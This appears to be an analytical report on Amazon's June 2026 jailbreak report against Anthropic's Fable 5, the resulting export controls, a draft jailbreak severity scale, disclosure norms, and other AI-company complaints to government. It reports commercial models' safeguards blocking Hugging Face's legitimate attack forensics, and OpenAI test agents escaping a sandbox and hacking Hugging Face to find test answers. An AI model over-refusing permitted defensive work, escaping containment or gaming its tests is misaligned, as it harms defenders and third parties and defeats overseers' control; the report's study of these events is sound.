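Moussouris is well qualified to judge the paper. She co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic picked her, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Her published review assesses Amazon's results and includes no tests of her own.

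Moussouris concluded that officials had misread the paper. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she thought Fable 5 was doing this for the researchers. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. A classifier now blocks the technique almost every time, so the first prediction looks too strong, but the rise in false alarms supports the second. She repeated the complaint in a later post, "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

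Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the open letter against the controls, which had about 100 signatures by 15 June. The signers included staff of Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Zoom. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reported their main argument, that security teams were already using other models, some of them open-source, to audit code. According to the letter, several American models and Chinese ones such as Kimi could review code as Fable 5 had done for Amazon. The signers were giving an opinion, and Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. Their letter is good evidence of what security professionals could already do with AI in June, but it can't confirm what Amazon found.

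The letter also went further than Anthropic does, saying that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An official who believed Anthropic's description had good reason to worry about any hole in the safeguards.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the most independent of the checkers, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is awkward for the department, which had restricted the model, but the wording is Anthropic's, and it describes the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong and still contain a flaw.

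A later outside test supports the same conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts to break them, whereas breaking those of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 per model. FAR.AI published this four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, so the result doesn't show how the June version would have performed. But it suggests that a government worried about jailbreaks in general could have found weaker safeguards at developers other than Anthropic.

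### The government's case

The administration has made its technical case mainly through short statements and unnamed officials. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes the administration's description of the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". That description was fair, since Amazon has serious security researchers and nobody has shown that they got anything wrong.

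The ease of the bypass is a better argument than the source's reputation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards separate the public from abilities Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Amazon got around part of those safeguards within about two days. On this view, how little effort that took matters more than the handful of simple flaws in the report, because the next bypass might expose more of these abilities, and officials who waited for proof of that would get it only from an attack.

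But this argument applies to every capable model. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic's reply that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed at Fable 5's launch that the institute had developed a jailbreak for that model, first for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks. GPT-5.5 nevertheless stayed on sale. If officials thought Amazon's finding was worse than these, they needed a reason specific to it, and the public evidence doesn't include one. They may have had intelligence about misuse that they couldn't share.

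Some of the hostility to the outside review was unrelated to its content. Kahn relays a claim from Axios' source that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", inflamed tensions and may have helped bring on the order. It didn't help that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis. Her politics have no bearing on whether Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws. A fairer complaint would have been that the company under suspicion had chosen its own reviewer.

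### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the scale borrows its approach from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft sorts jailbreaks into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

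A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the results. The scores below for Amazon's finding are illustrative. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published any.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Illustrative score for Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have, enough to speed up experts | Zero, if Anthropic's re-test is right |
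| Breadth | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Low: several flaws, but one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort or skill with AI models to produce an attack | Medium: simple to start, but with manual work afterwards |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily learn or stumble on the technique | Low to high, depending on the date |

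Discoverability is the hardest to score. The draft gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, which was roughly the situation on 11 June. It gives the maximum score to a technique so obvious that it is effectively public, and a reviewer could have argued for that score from the start. Within days the press had described the technique, partly because Moussouris had explained it to show how harmless it was. Fable 5 was offline by then, but Anthropic could hardly bring it back without a fix.

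Under the draft's rules, the zero for capability gain in the first row makes the finding CJS-0 whatever the other three scores are. Anyone who wants a higher rating has to show that the technique gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. If it had brought out skills that only Mythos has, the first score could have been as high as 4, and the technique's simplicity would then have made the finding more severe.

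Reviewers can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that the developer has no prospect of a fix. Moussouris defended Fable 5 by claiming that nobody could fix this behaviour, but that claim would have counted against the model if the finding had scored above zero.

Measuring the gain against existing tools also means that a rating goes out of date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. Today it would score zero because, as SecurityBrief UK noted in its report on the draft, scanners and existing models can already find the flaw. This is a sound way to measure added danger, but it means that when one company sells a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of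 other companies' models get lower severity ratings.

Anthropic wrote the draft after the order and gave its own incident the lowest possible rating. That doesn't make the criteria wrong, and CNAS published a similar set before the controls ended: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting answers are, how widely the technique can spread, and whether it survives long, multi-step tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for the last of these. The larger difference is who does the scoring. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and try them on other companies' models. Anthropic did something close to this itself in June, but the result would have been more credible from an agency with no commercial interest in it.

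The scale has developed since July but is still a proposal. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and Amazon, had proposed a similar rating system. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which match three of Anthropic's criteria closely enough to suggest that the Forum built on the earlier draft. Rivals who write a standard together run some antitrust risk, and officials can still act on a jailbreak without scoring it.

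### How long a developer gets to make repairs

For flaws in ordinary software, security researchers follow a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker confirms the flaw and repairs it, and the finder publishes once the repair is out or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between finders and makers, normally allows 45 days.

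Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy spoke to officials, which is shorter than even the emergency deadline for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Anthropic had a working repair by 30 June, 18 days after the order, so a 45-day period would have been more than enough.

The comparison is a little unfair to Amazon, because those deadlines govern publication and Amazon published nothing. People who find serious software flaws also often bring in a coordinator early, and some coordinators work closely with government. This case was different because the officials who heard about the flaw could take the product off the market, and there was no understanding that they would let the developer try to fix it first.

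AI developers have adopted only some of the flaw-reporting practices used in software security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argued that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lagged far behind. It called for standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with legal protection for participants, and a way to share each report with everyone the flaw might affect. Sharing reports matters because a jailbreak of one company's model may also work on another's, whereas a software bug usually affects only one program.

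Some of these arrangements existed by June. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, and *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example. Amazon had joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Jassy reportedly told Bessent he was concerned about every company's models, and the Forum gave Amazon a suitable way to warn the other developers as well as Anthropic. Amazon has not said whether it used the Forum to do so.

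Anthropic's HackerOne programme gave people without such connections a way to report jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes the terms. Anyone can submit a suspected cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. They may also report it to other affected companies, and may publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for submissions. It has promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and to work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks once it has confirmed them.

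AI Frontiers considers these terms unusually open because most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, but it wants Anthropic to extend the terms to chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The programme would have made little difference to Amazon, which reached Anthropic without it. An agreed repair period that officials also respected might have kept Fable 5 online.

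## Other cases in which AI companies took complaints about each other to government

On 10 June 2026, the day before Jassy took Amazon's finding to officials, Anthropic sent Congress a letter accusing people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Anthropic's models on a huge scale. Since 2024, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk have also gone to public authorities or the courts about another AI company or its owner. Most of them put their complaints in writing, so these cases are easier to reconstruct than Amazon's calls.

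### Meta, Musk and OpenAI's change of status

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later decided to become a for-profit company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had a say in whether and how it could do so because his office supervises charities in the state.

Meta, which trains its own AI models, wrote to California attorney general Rob Bonta on 12 December 2024 and asked him to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The Wall Street Journal reported the letter the next day. According to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024), Meta feared the conversion would set a precedent for start-ups to enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they are about to make money. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too* quotes Meta's prediction of more ventures that are "notionally charitable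 until they are potentially profitable". Meta also pointed out that OpenAI had raised billions of dollars from investors under its original structure.

Meta needed no inside knowledge to make this argument because OpenAI's plans and fundraising were public. Bonta could judge the reasoning without trusting Meta, which mattered because Meta had an obvious interest in making it harder for a competitor to raise money.

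In October 2025 Bonta announced that OpenAI could go ahead with the change after it made concessions on how it would use its charitable assets, on safety and on staying in California. His statement, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), also dates the start of his investigation to about a year and a half earlier, in the spring of 2024. Meta's letter can't have started the investigation, because Meta wrote it roughly eight months later. The letter may have made the conditions stricter, but no public evidence shows that it did.

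Musk mostly used the courts. He co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later launched a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of betraying the organisation's founding mission. CalMatters (2025) described his attempt to block OpenAI's conversion as part of that lawsuit.

Musk's amended complaint also named Bonta as a party. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta asked the federal judge to dismiss him from the case. He cited the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal court, and argued that Musk had no valid claim against him anyway. Unlike a letter, a lawsuit requires a response, so Bonta was defending himself against one of OpenAI's competitors while he was still investigating OpenAI.

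On 6 April 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, urging them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates. Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Particle News reports that OpenAI also accused Musk of coordinating with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and said his lawsuit sought more than $100 billion from OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, enough to cripple it.

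According to Reuters, OpenAI said in an August 2025 court filing that Musk had tried to enlist Zuckerberg in a bid to buy OpenAI, and that Zuckerberg had not joined. An invitation that Zuckerberg turned down is weak evidence of coordination, although OpenAI may have had other evidence. Kwon sent the letter three weeks before jury selection in Musk's case was due to begin, when any sign of official interest in Musk's conduct would have helped OpenAI. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter.

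### Reports that Chinese developers copied American models

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Developers often do this with their own models, and Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models through networks of fake accounts, against its terms of service.

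OpenAI complained first, beginning privately soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. In evidence quoted by The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

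Eleven days later, Anthropic made its first accusation in public. It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic slams Chinese AI firms for harvesting data from its Claude chatbot* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Although DeepSeek was by far the best known of the three in Washington, it accounted for less than 1% of the total.

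The June letter about Alibaba described a larger campaign. Anthropic addressed it to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. According to Euronext, the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that Anthropic also told White House officials, and that the operators had concentrated on software engineering and on tasks where the model works through many steps by itself.

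Spread evenly, those figures come to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might produce, so a single account would have revealed little. Anthropic could detect the campaign only by comparing thousands of accounts, and only Anthropic had the records to do that. The company is therefore best placed to describe the copying, but everyone else has to rely on its word, particularly about who was behind the accounts, since the people running them were hiding their identities.

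Anthropic also had a lot to gain, because a cheaper competitor trained on Claude's answers could take its customers. Thousands of authors had accused Anthropic of violating their copyrights, which was somewhat similar to what Anthropic was complaining about. The figures could still be accurate despite Anthropic's commercial interest and the accusations against it.

Other evidence supports the general charge. Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House committee in April that all the major American AI companies, including Google and xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distillation. The American companies compete fiercely with each other, and each was describing activity on its own systems. But they share an interest in restricting Chinese competitors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their interests differed.

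#### How the government responded

In April 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, adopted the companies' complaint in a memo accusing China and other foreign actors of distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, his two main concerns were that foreign developers could sell seemingly comparable models at a fraction of the cost and that they could deliberately remove the original model's security protections. OpenAI and Anthropic executives later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected such campaigns from China.

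Penalties were slower to come. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in late June that existing export controls did not cover large-scale distillation. The administration nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign companies, but held back for diplomatic reasons before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reported this less than a week after the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic. The stated reason for the proposed listing was DeepSeek's help to China's military and intelligence services, not copying.

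In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The Commerce Department had lifted its ban on foreign access to Fable 5 three weeks earlier. Anthropic's defence in June had relied partly on the abilities of Kimi K2.7, a model made by Moonshot, which Anthropic had accused in February of copying Claude.

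On 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much Chinese AI owes to distillation. The agencies can gather intelligence that companies can't, but they probably relied on the developers' own records for the prompts sent from the accounts involved. If so, the advisory is only partly independent confirmation.

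By November the pressure was affecting Chinese developers' plans. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast concerns chips, which the US government had been restricting for years before anyone complained about distillation, so American developers bear little responsibility for the expected delay.

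### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, reported an attack to the authorities without knowing that another AI company was responsible. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and took credentials.

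The agents came from OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. For the test, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. It had confined the agents to a sandbox, an environment with no direct route to the internet, but they found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting the sandbox to the outside. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's explanation that the agents reasoned Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test.

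Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and still did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI did not know either. According to a Reuters investigation carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the attack around 20 July. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

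Accounts differ slightly on who told whom. Reuters' sources said OpenAI alerted Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's later lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, says that by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Both can be true if OpenAI recognised its own agents from Hugging Face's public post, as two of Reuters' sources believed. In either case, federal investigators heard about the attack from Hugging Face before OpenAI knew it had anything to report.

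An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident because, as KQED explains, the requirement covers only cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm, not this kind of safety test. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation.

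A second affected company became known through the press. On 28 July, a Modal Labs executive told Reuters that the same agents had hacked something belonging to one of its customers, and he confirmed this to Axios for *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

Hugging Face's motives were much less open to question than Meta's or Amazon's, since it could hardly have been trying to damage a competitor it had not identified. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It instead ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and its post recommended that other defenders keep such a model ready. That advice suits its business, since its site exists partly to distribute models of that kind. But the post added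 that this was no argument against safeguards on commercial models, and Hugging Face took its complaint about the blocked work to the developers concerned.

#### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His agreement with OpenAI from the year before required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, so he already had a reason to ask how the incident had happened. He announced a formal investigation in September, and at the end of the month his office served the subpoena described in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Park reported that fifteen Republican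 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate controls. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each proven violation of its unfair competition law. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

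OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) cites a company spokesperson who said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested either side's account.

### The cases compared

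| Who complained about whom | Authority | Route | Evidence offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta about OpenAI, December 2024 | California's attorney general | Letter, in the press the next day | Argument from OpenAI's public plans and fundraising | An investigation that was already under way ended in October 2025; OpenAI converted, with conditions |
| Musk about OpenAI, from 2024 | Federal court, with California's attorney general as a party | Lawsuit | Claims that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission | The attorney general asked to leave the case; a judge sent the claims to a jury |
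| OpenAI about Musk, April 2026 | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Letter | Claims of attempted takeover and coordination with Zuckerberg | California said it was reviewing the letter |
| OpenAI about DeepSeek, 2025 and February 2026 | House select committee on China | Private approaches, then a memo | Activity on accounts it linked to DeepSeek employees | The White House made similar accusations in April |
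| Anthropic about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February 2026 | No single authority; an appeal to policymakers | Public post | Counts of exchanges for each company | The White House accused Moonshot in July |
| Anthropic about Alibaba, June 2026 | Two senators and White House officials | Letter | Dates, and counts of accounts and exchanges | US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September |
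| Hugging Face about an unknown attacker, July 2026 | FBI | Report to law enforcement | Traces of the attack in its own systems | OpenAI identified itself; California sued it in November |

Amazon's report looks unusual beside these cases because complaints between AI companies usually have much slower and smaller effects. The June order restricting Fable 5 came about a day after Jassy spoke to officials. Meta waited ten months for a decision and did not get what it asked for. The agencies issued their advisory almost seven months after OpenAI's memo, and it accused the Chinese companies but did not punish them. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face intrusion.

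Officials' powers and willingness to act seem to explain the difference better than the strength of the evidence. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba included dates and a count of tens of millions of exchanges, whereas Amazon had a handful of simple software flaws. But the Commerce Department had a power it could use against Anthropic by sending a letter. It had no equally convenient rule against distillation, and the White House was reluctant to upset China before a summit. Amazon also went to people who could act that day. A senator can hold a hearing and a state attorney general can investigate, but neither can take a model off the market that quickly.

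The complaints also differ in how easily an official can check them. Anyone could check Meta's argument against published law. Hugging Face's evidence was on its own servers, but OpenAI later confirmed the main point against its own interest, which is strong evidence. The distillation complaints are the hardest to check because the proof is in the complaining company's private records. Before acting on one, officials should ask to see those records and ideally compare them with records from other developers whose services the same accounts may have used.

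The same few companies keep appearing on both sides of these complaints. OpenAI has complained about DeepSeek and Musk, and both Meta and Musk have complained about OpenAI. Anthropic asked the US government for help against Alibaba two days before the government restricted Anthropic's own models. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. He was one of the officials Anthropic had planned to meet in June about restoring that model. A developer in that position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials, which may affect what it reports and how strongly it objects to being reported.

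Nobody in the table complained as a shareholder in the company they complained about. Musk comes closest because he co-founded OpenAI, but he had left years earlier and ran a competitor. None of these cases therefore closely matches Amazon's position as both investor and competitor.

In November 2026 four organisations with no product to sell, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. They argue in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that none of the five can reliably control its models. They cite incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Meta and Musk, by contrast, each asked for action against one competitor. An AI company would find it awkward to make the broader argument, since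 the remedy would apply to its own models too.

### Complaints that leave no record

These cases are a biased sample of what AI companies tell officials about each other. A complaint usually becomes public because the company that made it wanted publicity, someone leaked it, or the government did something dramatic. If fifty companies phoned officials about a competitor and only one call led to an order, the public would hear about only that call, and it would seem that complaints always work.

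OpenAI's early warnings to officials about DeepSeek are a partial exception. The company raised its concerns privately around the beginning of 2025, and the press reported this a year later, when Bloomberg obtained the memo to Congress. If OpenAI had been satisfied with the response, or had given up, outsiders might never have learned of the warnings. It still isn't clear which officials the company spoke to or what they did.

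Complaints that succeeded privately are also missing from the public record. An official who hears of a flaw may call the developer, which then fixes it, and neither has a reason to announce this. A company may also get what it wants just by threatening to go to the authorities.

The bias also affects which routes appear in the public record. Five of the seven complaints in the table reached the authorities, or the public, as letters, memos or posts, and journalists obtained or summarised most of them within days. Letters are easy to leak and quote. It is also easy to write one for a wider audience than its addressee, which may be why Meta chose a phrase like "seismic implications for Silicon Valley". Phone calls like Jassy's could be far more common than letters without the public record showing it.

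California's investigation of OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much can stay hidden, although it covers incidents at one developer rather than complaints between companies. According to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had already made public. The state learned about the rest because its investigators asked. No comparable authority has asked Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft how often they have called an official about another company's model, and there is no public register of such calls against which to check their answers.

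Openness can also make a company look worse than its competitors. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. Similarly, companies that publish their letters appear to complain more than companies that make their complaints by phone.

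## What a rival or an investor gains and loses by reporting

A company can be right about a danger and still profit from reporting it. Economists have studied when complaining to the authorities benefits the complainant, and how far an official should trust someone who gains from being believed. Their models are simple, but they allow rough estimates of what Amazon stood to gain and lose in June.

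### Raising rivals' costs

In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise a little too. Competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, which lets the firm win customers or raise its own price. In their model, the firm is sure to gain if, at its existing level of sales, the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

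Suppose a new safety rule costs one AI developer $10 per customer and its competitor $2. If the market price rises by $4, the competitor earns $2 more on each customer it keeps. It would have a reason to lobby for the rule whether or not the rule made anyone safer.

Raising a rival's costs is cheaper than a price war, in which a firm loses money now and hopes its rival gives up later. Higher costs hurt the rival immediately, and the firm benefits even if the rival stays in business. If a government imposes the costs, the firm may only have to pay for a letter or a phone call.

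The export control directive of 12 June put the whole burden on Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level. Competitors could therefore take Anthropic's customers without facing restrictions themselves. But the official added that any future model at that level would also have to go through the administration, and another source called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". A competitor years behind Mythos therefore had more to gain than one months away from matching it, which would soon face the same burden.

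A company can raise a rival's costs by reporting a real flaw, which also benefits the public. But the theory suggests that a company with this motive will look harder for flaws in its competitors' products than in its own, and report minor flaws as well as serious ones.

### What Amazon has at stake in Anthropic

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic became much clearer in November 2026, when Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon holds 14.6% of the company after the sale, worth about $161 billion at that price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which takes the figure from the final prospectus. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic in total.

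Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. If it converted all of them, it would own 23.6%. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) gives the conversion price as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. Because Amazon can get an $83 share for about $5 or less, it loses almost as much from a fall in the price as it would if it already owned the share, so 23.6% is the better measure of its exposure. Amazon can convert notes only while its stake is at or below 12%, a limit it chose not to waive for the share sale. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic filed in October also make further Amazon funding depend on milestones, but Anthropic blacked out the amounts of computing capacity involved.

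In June, Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned, but it valued its stake at $190.4 billion, according to *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026). That was about a fifth of the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in May. Changes in Anthropic's value also affect Amazon's profits. Fortune reported that in the first quarter of 2026, Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic investment.

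As a supplier, Amazon is better protected. Anthropic has committed to pay it at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, regardless of how much computing power Anthropic uses. Amazon also keeps a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through its cloud. According to Lichtenberg, sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes each of these three companies as an investor, customer, distributor and competitor, and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

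#### The claim that Amazon has a board seat

Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), published two days after the order, lists "board member" among Amazon's roles at Anthropic. If that were true, Amazon would have reported a company it helped direct, and might have seen confidential board papers about Fable 5.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, Amazon holds non-voting shares and so cannot vote for directors, and the trust that chooses most directors is meant to consist of people with no financial interest in Anthropic.

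The founders have held 50.1% of the general vote only since the share sale, so the prospectus alone doesn't show who sat on the board in June. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, voting preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The seventh seat was empty. The post doesn't link any of these seats to Amazon.

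Amazon negotiated other kinds of access. UKTN (2024) listed rights to consult with Anthropic, to advise it on key business issues and to hear first about a change of control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether the partnership gave Amazon "material influence", the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under UK merger rules. It closed the case in 2024 without a deeper investigation.

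The board seat claim is therefore almost certainly wrong. Tech Times also reported that Amazon was spending $100 billion on cloud services, when Anthropic had promised to pay that money to Amazon. Amazon could tell Anthropic's management what it thought of Fable 5, but it had no vote on whether to withdraw the model.

### The investor's choice as an inequality

A company that owns part of a developer and also competes with it has to set its gains from a report against its losses. It comes out ahead if

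H + C + G > sL + R

| Symbol | Meaning | In Amazon's case |
|---|---|---|
| H | Harm to the investor that the report prevents | Attacks on its own systems and its cloud customers; a fall in the value of its shares after a serious attack |
| C | Competitive gain | More sales of its own Nova models; a higher value for its stake in OpenAI |
| G | Official goodwill | Better standing with the agencies that buy its cloud services or regulate it |
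| s | The fraction of the developer that the investor owns | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all notes converted |
| L | The value the developer loses because of the report | Lost sales and damage to Anthropic's reputation |
| R | Damage to the investor's relationship with the developer | Future computing contracts, resale fees and early access to models |

Each term except s, which is a fraction, is an amount of money multiplied by its probability, because the investor has to decide before it knows what officials will do. H covers only harm that the investor would suffer or that its managers care about. An attack on a hospital with no connection to Amazon wouldn't count in a purely commercial calculation.

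If a report led to an order that cut the developer's $965 billion valuation by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, L would be about $48 billion. Amazon's share of that loss would be about $7.0 billion if it owns 14.6% of the developer, and $11.4 billion if it owns 23.6%. Before reporting, Amazon would need to expect H, C and G together to at least equal its share of the loss plus R.

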